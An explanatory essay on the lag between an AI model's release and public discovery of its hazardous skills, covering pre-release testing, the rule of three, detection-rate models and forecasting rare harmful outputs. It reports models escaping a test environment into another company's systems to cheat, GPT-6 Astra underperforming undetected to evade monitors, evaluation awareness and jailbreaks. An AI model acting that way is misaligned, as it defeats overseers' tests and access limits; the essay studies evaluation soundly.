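# How long it takes the public to discover hazardous skills in released AI models

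## What counts as discovery, and when the clock starts

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it. It also picks up skills that nobody added individually, such as translation and programming, so nobody has a complete list of what a new model can do. Before a company releases a model, its staff and a few invited specialists test it for days or weeks, mostly looking for hazardous skills, which are abilities that make serious harm easier. After release, as many as hundreds of millions of people use the model, and some of them find abilities that the testers missed.

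The discovery lag is the time between the release of the first model with a skill and the first report of that skill to reach a wide audience. A company that knew the usual lag could limit a new model to a small group of users for about that long before opening it to everyone. The lag is hard to determine, even for a single famous case.

### GPT-3 and the tweet

The famous case dates from 2020 and involves a harmless skill. Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described it at a conference in February 2023. While training an earlier model, GPT-3, OpenAI's staff found that it could speak Italian and write code in the programming language Python, neither of which they had anticipated. They learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that it could also make websites in JavaScript, the language that web browsers run. Amodei concluded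 that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what a model can do. He also worried that someone could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it.

The Washington Post reported the remark in *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), which The Day reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. Later that year, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from companies, universities and think tanks, quoted it to support the view that releasing models to groups of users has been a key way of learning the models' limits.

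Amodei did not say whose tweet it was. The most likely author is Sharif Shameem, head of a start-up called Debuild. Business Insider later covered his July 2020 demonstration of building a website from a plain description. Two of his tweets could be the one Amodei meant. The first, which survives alongside Duman's *Having gpt-3 write some css for me*, showed a tool that turned a described page layout into JSX, an extension of JavaScript. The tweet's number, which encodes the time of posting, dates it to 13 July. The second announced a working app in React, a JavaScript library. A developer copied it, with its date of 17 July, into a post titled *If any of you are on Twitter and following the tech trends*. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless* quotes the programmer John Carmack, who called the finding that GPT-3 could write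 code "almost accidental".

These dates fit Amodei's story, but not his figure of a million people. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020 and opened the model to outside developers in June. On 21 July, England's *Open AI's GPT-3 language model is blowing minds* (2020) still described a private beta that admitted testers a few at a time. The Dynamically Typed newsletter issue *One month in, GPT-3-powered OpenAI API demos take the web by storm* describes the same gradual expansion. There must have been far fewer than a million users, and one of them found the skill in about a month. Amodei's million is better read as a figure of speech for "many more people than a company employs".

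Writing JavaScript was also arguably not a new skill, since OpenAI already knew that GPT-3 wrote Python, and a model that writes one programming language may well write another. Whether it counts as a separate discovery depends on how finely one divides skills, and a finer division yields more discoveries, many of them quick and minor. Still, a skill's similarity to a known one is a poor guide to how well a model performs it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that GPT-3's overall error fell smoothly as OpenAI made the model larger, while particular skills appeared abruptly. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was correct 8% of the time, and the full model, with 175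 billion, was correct 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had little reason to test the large one for arithmetic.

### Six dates

Writers can start or stop the clock for "the lag" at the end of training, the first internal use, the release, the first time anyone outside the company sees the skill, the public discovery, or the day a measured test confirms the skill, and they seldom specify which they mean. For GPT-3's web programming, this choice alone can change the lag from a negative number to six weeks or more.

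| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| End of training, some time before the May 2020 paper | Shameem's first tweet, 13 July | More than six weeks |
| Private beta opens, June 2020 | Shameem's first tweet, 13 July | About a month |
| Private beta opens, June 2020 | England's press report, 21 July | Five to six weeks |
| Anyone can sign up without an invitation | Shameem's first tweet, 13 July | Below zero |

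The last row reflects a real ambiguity about when a model is released. The release date is the first day that people other than the developer and its chosen testers can use the model, but the beta users OpenAI admitted from a waiting list could be considered either customers or chosen testers. Other companies' products make the date even less clear. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3, whose players found that they could get it to discuss any topic. In effect, they had access to the general model, whatever stage OpenAI's own release had reached.

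It is also hard to decide which model first "had" a skill. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, through the wording of a request or by giving it tools. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, who can do more with a better toolbox. If a skill appears only when someone connects a two-year-old model to a newly written program, the clock still starts at the model's release, but most of the lag is the time it took to invent the program. Further training on new data, by contrast, changes the model itself, so a skill that appears only afterwards arguably belongs to a new model with its own release date.

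For some purposes, starting the clock at release is too late. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued this in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It says that testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the buyer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public as soon as it exists. Thieves may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while the company uses it internally. METR therefore wants companies to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, though it grants that tests before release prevent many harms.

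In January 2025 this was largely an argument about the future, but eighteen months later there was a case. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts the episode. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and reported a two-week pause in part of its training. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and external use. Release is still the right starting point for measuring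 how long the public takes to find a skill, but not for measuring how long a danger has existed without anyone knowing.

The end of the interval is just as uncertain. First sighting, the moment anyone outside the company first notices a skill, may leave no trace. Shameem had good reason to publicize a model's talent for building websites, but someone who finds that a model is good at breaking into banks would want to keep quiet, and could use the skill while defenders do not know to prepare. Even public reports can go unnoticed. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* recounts that people trying an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot had complained about it in forum posts before its conduct made headlines in February 2023.

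A measured test usually comes last, but it doesn't have to. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that after a few days of internal tests on Astra, an unreleased model, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had pointed the same way, showing that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This confirmation came 25 days after the public warning. The discovery lag as defined above is negative, because the public heard of the skill before it could use the model.

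### Skills, behaviours and bypasses

CSIS offers a workable test for whether something alarming that users find in a model is a hazardous skill. A skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm, and how dangerous it is depends on who is using it. For example, advice on handling a virus adds little for someone without a laboratory but may add a good deal for someone who has one. GPT-3's ability to write JavaScript was not hazardous by this standard, so its discovery is evidence about hazardous skills only by analogy.

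Unwanted behaviour is different from a hazardous skill. The Day reports that within about a week of its launch, the Bing chatbot had called a German student a threat to its security, insisted that the year was still 2022 and declared its love for a New York Times columnist. This was embarrassing for Microsoft, but it didn't help anyone do something they could not do before. A long conversation was enough to bring out the behaviour, and users could easily recognise it. Other unwanted behaviour takes longer to surface. Anderljung and colleagues mention a nonsense word that made GPT-3 malfunction, which a user came across years after the model's release.

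A safeguard bypass, often called a jailbreak, is a way to get a model to do something its developer has tried to block. Press reports that a new model was "broken within hours" nearly always refer to the time taken to find a bypass. People looking for one know which barrier they need to get past because the model refuses their request, and they can see at once whether they have succeeded. Someone who comes across an unknown skill has no refusal to guide them and may lack the expertise to recognise what the model has produced. Anderljung and colleagues accordingly treat bypasses and unknown skills as separate regulatory problems, but they connect the two because a developer cannot build a safeguard against a skill it does not know about. A bypass found within hours is therefore not evidence that hazardous skills are discovered within hours, though it can affect the timing by exposing a skill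 that the safeguard had hidden.

### Testing from a list

Testers miss skills partly because of how companies organise the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical example, covers three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each area, the company writes a threat model, a description of how the harm would happen, and uses it to set thresholds. One threshold is giving a novice with basic training meaningful help towards making a known biological weapon. The company then builds or adopts tests to show whether a model has reached these thresholds, and a model that has needs stronger safeguards.

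OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the skill to harm, and that harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be impossible to cause in the same way with pre-existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Finally, the danger must be measurable. This is sensible, since a company can't enforce a threshold it has no way to check, but it keeps dangers nobody knows how to test for off the main list. OpenAI keeps a second list for areas that need more research, including nuclear weapons and models that deliberately underperform in tests, but neither list covers skills nobody has thought of.

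The lists also change, so a skill's place in the testing regime can shift even if models have become no better or worse at it. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework, to deal with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for its legal duties in California and the European Union that covers "harmful manipulation".

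OpenAI defends the approach by arguing that only a limited number of skills could cause new harms on this scale. If so, it is better to test those few skills deeply than to test many superficially. The Astra case supports this, because the skill was on the list and a few days of testing raised the alarm. But the approach cannot provide assurance about skills that are not on the list. Anderljung and colleagues judge it nearly impossible to test exhaustively for all the tasks a general-purpose model might do well. Ganguli and colleagues chose the example of predicting, from a short description, whether a criminal defendant would offend again, because nobody was offering language models for that purpose. Few testers would have put that skill on any list.

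### Two biases in the evidence

Any collection of known cases leaves out the skills that nobody has found yet. This shortens the apparent lag, and the effect can be large. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each hidden skill has the same chance of coming to light in every month, and that the average wait is *m* months. Someone who draws up a list of cases *T* months after release will see only the waits shorter than *T*, and their average is

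*m* − *T* / (*e*^(*T*/*m*) − 1).

If skills take 24 months on average to discover, a list drawn up after 12 months includes about 39% of them, with an average lag of five and a half months. A list drawn up after five years gives an average of nearly 19 months, which is still too low. Medical researchers face a similar problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, but they can correct for it because they know how many patients they enrolled. Nobody knows how many undiscovered skills a model has. Ganguli and colleagues observe that developers and users may be unaware of most of what a model can do until some input happens to reveal it.

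The other bias comes from the press. Faults found in the week of a launch get more coverage because the product is already in the news. The Bing chatbot's outbursts were reported around the world while Microsoft was still advertising it. Slow discoveries tend to appear in technical papers about models that the public has stopped talking about. For example, Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, notes that GPT-3's ability to do better on hard problems by writing out its reasoning was discovered only several months after wide release. Far fewer people outside the field heard of that than of Shameem's tweets. The size of this bias is a matter of judgement, but it skews the record in the same direction as the missing cases, so an average taken from well-known examples is more likely to be too short than too long.

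## Why many users find what a small test team misses

Users try a new model so many more times than its testers do that some rare skills will almost certainly surface only after release. It is fairly easy to estimate how soon a rare skill will appear in someone's conversation, but much harder to estimate how soon the public will hear of it, because that depends on who sees it and whether they understand what they are seeing.

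### Testers and users in numbers

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours testing it, an average of about twelve and a half hours each. One team of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement judged how useful the model would be for planning a violent attack. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT with instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as web pages, and reported 47 findings, of which 10 were notable. Microsoft had more than 70 of its own specialists test the model for several weeks and used software to generate almost a million hostile conversations, covering 18 areas of harm.

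OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them spent one minute a week with a model, together they would match the 5,000 hours of GPT-5 testing in about two and a half minutes. The comparison is rough, since the user figure covers all of OpenAI's products and the tests took place a year earlier. But even if only one user in a hundred had the model, they would match the testing time in a little over four hours.

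For later models, OpenAI has reported trials that are closer to everyday use. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 partners who had access to the model before release. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. These trials are still far smaller than a single day of public use.

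Outside testers have also been short of time. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some were getting days with a model instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a company that does such testing, adds that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

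This began to change in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Such access gives testers more time and better information, but it doesn't let them try a model in hundreds of millions of conversations, as the public does.

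### The chance of seeing something rare

Suppose that a skill shows itself in a fraction *p* of all conversations. The chance that a single conversation does not show it is 1 − *p*. If the conversations are independent of each other, the chance that none of *n* conversations shows it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

When *p* is small, this is very nearly 1 − *e*^(−*np*), where *np* is the number of cases one would expect in *n* conversations.

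If a skill appears in one conversation in a million, a team that holds 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. With a million conversations, the chance rises to 63%. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, the skill will appear about 100 times a day, and the first case will occur on average within 15 minutes of release.

A hundred million is a realistic figure. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), deployed language models receive billions of queries a day, while a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands. The paper uses a more general version of the formula, in which each query has its own probability of producing the unwanted answer, and develops a way to forecast rare answers from small samples.

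The same arithmetic shows that a clean test is weak evidence that a skill is absent. Suppose testers hold *n* conversations and never see the skill. Statisticians find the largest *p* still reasonably compatible with this result by setting the chance of seeing nothing, (1 − *p*)^*n*, equal to 5% and solving for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. They call this 95% upper bound on *p* the rule of three.

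If testers don't see the skill in 10,000 conversations, it could still appear in as many as 3 conversations in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be up to 30,000 cases daily. To lower the upper bound to one case a day, the testers would need 300 million conversations without seeing the skill, as many as the public holds in three days.

Microsoft's nearly one million hostile conversations could reveal rarer harms than a smaller test, but they had to cover 18 areas of harm. If Microsoft divided them evenly, each area got about 55,000, and finding no harm in one area would leave an upper bound of about 1 in 18,500 on how often it occurs in such conversations. However, hostile conversations should bring out a harm that testers are looking for much more often than ordinary ones do. A clean result from 55,000 of them is therefore stronger evidence of safety than the same result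 from 55,000 requests for help with homework, at least for harms on the testers' list.

### From occurrence to report

A skill can appear in a conversation without anyone learning of it. The user may not notice, may not understand, or may have no wish to tell anyone. Suppose that the public holds *N* conversations a day and that a share *r* of the occurrences leads someone to notice the skill and publish it. There are then *Np* occurrences a day and, on average, *Npr* published reports a day. The expected wait for the first report, and so the expected discovery lag, is

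1 / (*Npr*) days.

With 100 million conversations a day, a skill that appears once in a million conversations, and one occurrence in 1,000 leading to a report, the expected lag is 10 days. This is an illustrative model. The values are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody should read them as measurements. They do show how strongly the answer depends on recognition:

| How often the skill appears | 1 occurrence in 10 reported | 1 in 1,000 reported | 1 in 100,000 reported |
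|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 conversations | 1.4 minutes | 2.4 hours | 10 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.4 hours | 10 days | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 days | 2.7 years | 274 years |

The lag depends only on the product of *p* and *r*, so a ten-day lag could result from a common skill that hardly anyone recognises or a very rare one that is obvious to everyone who sees it. These cases are very different for anyone worried about harm, because the skill will have appeared an average of 1/*r* times by the first report, however many users there are.

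Even when the formula is right, actual lags vary widely by chance. A skill with an expected lag of 10 days has a 5% chance of staying unreported for more than 30. Averaging over different skills can mislead even more. Suppose half of all hidden skills are easy to recognise and users report one in 100 occurrences of them, but only one in 100,000 occurrences of the rest. If each skill appears 100 times a day, the easy ones take an average of one day to be reported and the hard ones 1,000 days, so the overall average is about 500 days. Putting the average value of *r* into the formula would give two days. A few quick discoveries therefore provide almost no information about how long the slow ones will take.

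### Where the calculation breaks down

Users do not pick their requests at random. OpenAI lists writing, coding and health among the most common uses of ChatGPT, and a million more conversations about cover letters will not reveal a skill in chemistry. The chance of discovering a specialised skill depends on the number of conversations that come close to using it, which may be a tiny fraction of the total. Someone who suspects that a skill exists and looks for it can find it far faster than by chance. Good testers do this, so a simple count of conversations understates their ability to find the dangers they know about.

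Jones and colleagues also note that requests in testing can differ from those in real use in kind as well as in number, so a larger test set of the wrong kind does not help. A developer can partly correct for this by using data from a trial with real users, but people's requests also change over time.

A model may behave differently under test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are increasingly learning to tell when someone is evaluating them. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, mostly in tests where the company had pushed it to evade its monitors. If a model underperforms on a hazardous skill during testing, then *p* is lower in the test than in ordinary use, and the rule of three can make the model seem safer than it is, however many clean test conversations there are.

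Users may also fail to recognize a skill that takes rare expertise to judge. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 350 questions about what had gone wrong in virology experiments. The median expert scored 22.1%, and all the models OpenAI compared did better. A user with no training could not tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and the scores suggest that many specialists would struggle too. If only one occurrence in a million reached someone able to judge it and willing to publish, the ten-day lag in the example would become 27 years. In practice, a planned test would probably find the skill first, and that discovery would depend little on the number of users.

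The formula also treats *p* as fixed, but *p* can stay close to zero for months or years and then jump. This happens when a skill depends on a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up its tasks and checks its results. OpenAI describes its test results for GPT-5 as a lower bound, because different scaffolds, further training or longer runs could produce stronger results than its testers saw.

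One can allow for this by adding up *Npr* day by day, using each day's value of *p*. If the total by day *T* is *A*, the chance that nobody has published a report by then is *e*^(−*A*). While no suitable scaffold exists, the total barely grows, however many people chat with the model. If someone writes a suitable scaffold 18 months after release, and the skill then appears in one conversation in a million, the expected lag is 18 months and 10 days, with the other values as before. Doubling the number of users would cut the 10 days to five, but it would shorten the 18 months only if some of the new users were likely to write scaffolds.

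### A comparison with software flaws

Computer security has long dealt with hidden dangers in products that millions of people use. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Some people who find these flaws keep them private, to use or sell. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI's role in finding software flaws, cites an estimate that other people independently find only about 5.7% of these privately held flaws each year. If that rate stayed constant, a flaw would remain private for 17 years on average, and about three-quarters would still be private after five years.

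Having more users does little to speed up the discovery of software flaws, because ordinary users are not looking for them and would seldom recognise one. Those who do find one may have good reason to keep quiet. According to another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, attackers exploited zero-days for an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw.

Tests that use unpublished software flaws can also be expensive to build. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder test of AI hacking, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Chris Canal, who heads EquiStamp, told Axios that to build it responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. He said a single zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

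Software flaws are an imperfect guide to skills in AI models. A flaw often needs one exact input to trigger it, but a model will usually show a skill in response to many different wordings, so skills should be easier to find. The 5.7% figure also covers only flaws that an expert has found and kept private, which leaves out the easy ones that several people find and report at once. It is therefore better evidence about skills that are hard to recognise than about skills in general, and it suggests that users could take many years to discover such hard-to-recognise skills, even if there are a huge number of users.

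The rate of discovery can also change abruptly when new searchers arrive. The older studies describe searches by people and by automated tools that feed programs random input. In 2026, with AI agents also searching, the number of disclosed software flaws more than doubled, and Lbath and colleagues found that reports of severe flaws at least a decade old, in widely used code, had become several times more frequent. The number of users had not changed much, but there were more and better searchers. If people set AI agents to look for hidden skills in other models, the delay in discovering those skills might also shrink.

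### Why estimates of danger lag behind

The calculations so far cover one model with one hidden skill. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study how far the testers' estimate of danger lags behind the actual danger across a series of increasingly capable models.

In one model of AI testing, danger is measured on a single scale. At any moment, the best AI system has a true level of danger that nobody can observe directly. Testers have tests for different levels. A test for a level the system has not reached always comes up negative, so there are no false alarms. A test for a level it has reached may detect the danger or miss it. Each part of the scale has a sensitivity, *k*, which is high where the testers have many good tests and low where they have few. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects.

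For the estimate to come out at or below some level *y*, every test between *y* and the true level has to miss. The probability of this is

exp(−∫ *k*(*u*) d*u*),

where the integral adds up the sensitivity from *y* to the true level. This is the same kind of expression as the *e*^(−*np*) for a run of clean conversations, with total sensitivity taking the place of the expected number of cases. If the sensitivity is constant, the estimate soon settles at an average of about 1/*k* below the truth. Because there are no false alarms, the error always goes in the same direction. Testers can be late in noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold, but never early.

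Bova and colleagues work through examples with a danger scale from 0 to 10, a threshold at 5, and danger that rises by one unit per time step. With a test sensitivity of 2 per unit of danger, the expected delay in detecting the crossing is 0.5 steps. With a sensitivity of 0.5, the expected delay is 1.5 steps, and there is a chance of just under 10% that the testers never detect the crossing.

Testers are more likely to miss the crossing if they run out of good tests. Suppose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to design tests for greater dangers. The better set of tests still detects the crossing about 90% of the time because it is strong between levels 5 and 6. The weaker set has a total sensitivity of only 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9 between the threshold and the top of the scale, so it misses the crossing with probability *e*^(−0.9), or about 40%. If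 the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both sets can miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

The weaker set's expected delay falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27 when its tests get worse, because the average includes only the crossings that the testers eventually detect. It leaves out the worst failures, which they never detect, just as a list of known cases leaves out undiscovered skills.

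Several things can make tests less sensitive where sensitivity matters most. Companies racing to release have little time for testing, and cuts in spending on new tests do the most harm to testing for the most severe dangers. Testers also use old estimates to help decide where to aim new tests, so if those estimates were too low, the new tests will be aimed too low as well and the errors will accumulate. But if testers spend everything on tests near a distant danger threshold, they cannot see the danger rising towards it. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe dangers.

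The exact numbers should not be taken seriously. Bova and colleagues grant that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, since real tests raise false alarms and real dangers do not line up on one scale. They looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and concluded that the sensitivity of either would be difficult to work out. They also measure delays in steps of AI progress, from when a threshold is crossed to when testers detect it, so these delays cannot be converted into a discovery lag in days. The useful result is the qualitative finding that a set of tests can track danger well for a long time and then quickly stop doing so once models' abilities exceed what the hardest tests can measure.

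Bova and colleagues doubt that release solves this problem, even though many more people can then test the model with no deadline. Companies still compete to look safe after release, which favours tests for risks that shrink as models improve. Independent teams that care about the most severe dangers have to divide their time between testing the released model and preparing for the next one. Bova and colleagues see little reason to expect estimates of danger to be revised quickly until a surprising and concrete hazard is found.

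## Forecasting rare harmful answers from small samples

The rule of three treats all clean test conversations alike, even though the model may have come close to a harmful answer in some of them. In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published a way to use these near misses to forecast how a model will behave across at least 100 times as many queries.

### Elicitation probability

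A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request 999 times and grant it on the next attempt. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one answer to it shows a particular behaviour, such as giving harmful instructions. Testers can estimate this probability by sending the query many times and measuring the share of answers that show the behaviour. They can calculate the probability of one exact sentence without repeating the query, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word.

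Testing a model only once on each request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, 74% produced at least one. Even for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

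Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a model that is about to receive *n* queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, or how well the most effective query works. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance that the model shows the behaviour at least once if it answers every query once:

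1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high when the other two measures are low. If each of 10,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the worst-query risk is 0.01%, but the aggregate risk, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer, is 63%.

### Fitting and extending the line

Much of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A small test will probably miss the worst of them, but the highest probabilities it does find give some information about them. In a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is roughly the level that 1 query in 100 reaches, and the highest is roughly the level that 1 in 1,000 reaches. The ten highest values therefore indicate how fast the probability rises as queries get rarer, and the forecast assumes that it keeps rising in the same way.

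To make the climb a straight line, Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

using natural logarithms. The score rises with *p* but has no upper limit, whereas *p* cannot exceed 1. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. An ordinary least-squares fit through the ten highest scores gives *a* and *b*. The forecast for *n* queries is the score *Q* that one query in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, and log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, so

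−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*, which gives *Q* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.

The last step in the published paper has log *n* − *b*, which is a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign. Converting the score *Q* back into a probability gives *p* = *e*^(−*e*^(−*Q*)), so each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks −ln *p* by the same proportion.

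Suppose that the top query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−4 among 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, and the forecast is that it will fall by another third with every further tenfold increase:

| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the top query | Elicitation probability | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
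| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |

The probability rose a hundredfold between the two measurements. Assuming the same rise at each step would give forecasts of 1% at 10,000 queries, 100% at 100,000 and an impossible figure after that. The sign of *b* also matters, because with the minus sign as printed, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be over 99% instead of 0.2%.

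The same line implies that about one query in 2.6 million has at least a 10% chance of success. If users sent 100,000 queries of this kind a day, they would send the first one with at least that chance after about 26 days on average. This rough estimate doesn't cover whether anyone would then report that query, and it depends heavily on a few observations. If the probability for the top query among 1,000 had been 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.27% instead of 1.7%.

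The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many observations tends towards one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially and so looks straight on a logarithmic scale. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel by analogy with the training of language models, where errors fall predictably as developers use more computing power. Trying more queries is also a kind of search for a better result. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but it doesn't prove that the tail has this shape, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

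### Tests on Claude models

The main experiment used requests for information about making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries about each substance, and the researchers removed any that contained the key word of the answer. They divided the rest into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each evaluation set to forecast the worst query in a deployment, then compared the forecast with the true value. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

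Checking every answer for usefulness would have been very expensive, so the researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of its key word. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so the many ordinary queries determined the forecast for the few extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

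| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

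The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, yet 72% of forecasts fell within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The method is usually fairly close but sometimes fails badly, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which has happened. The average error was smaller in larger tests, falling from 2.0 with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved.

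The results for behaviour frequency are more impressive, because Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only where a standard test would have found no query above the threshold. Their forecast of how many queries would cross it in deployment was typically off by a factor of about six, while the baseline was off by a factor of several thousand. The baseline's error was so large because a modest underestimate of the top scores becomes an enormous underestimate of how often queries exceed a fixed threshold.

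In a smaller trial that came closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries per substance and counted the answers that contained the key word anywhere. When the share of answers with the key word passed 50% for the worst query in deployment but not for the worst in evaluation, the forecast correctly predicted this 75% of the time. The paper gives the average error for worst-query risk as 17 percentage points in one place and 12 in another. The error was 29 points when the researchers assumed that no deployment query would be worse than the worst evaluation query.

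Another experiment, which involved no attacker, measured how likely a model was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different standing instructions. Companies that build products on a model give it such instructions, for example to act as a health assistant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 of them for the experiment. On individual questions, forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When the researchers combined the results of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate.

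### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum later explained some of the errors by separating the part that comes from chance from the parts that depend on the model. With only ten points, chance tends to make the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. This fits the original results, in which forecasts were more often too high than too low. The curve's real shape also affects the error, making the forecast too low if the highest scores climb faster than a straight line and too high if they level off.

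A more serious error arises when the test lacks a whole kind of query. Suppose 1 in 10,000 queries is of a kind that is unusually effective at producing harmful answers. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 90% chance of containing none of these, but a deployment of 90,000 will contain about nine. A line fitted to a test without them describes only the ordinary queries, even if it fits those well.

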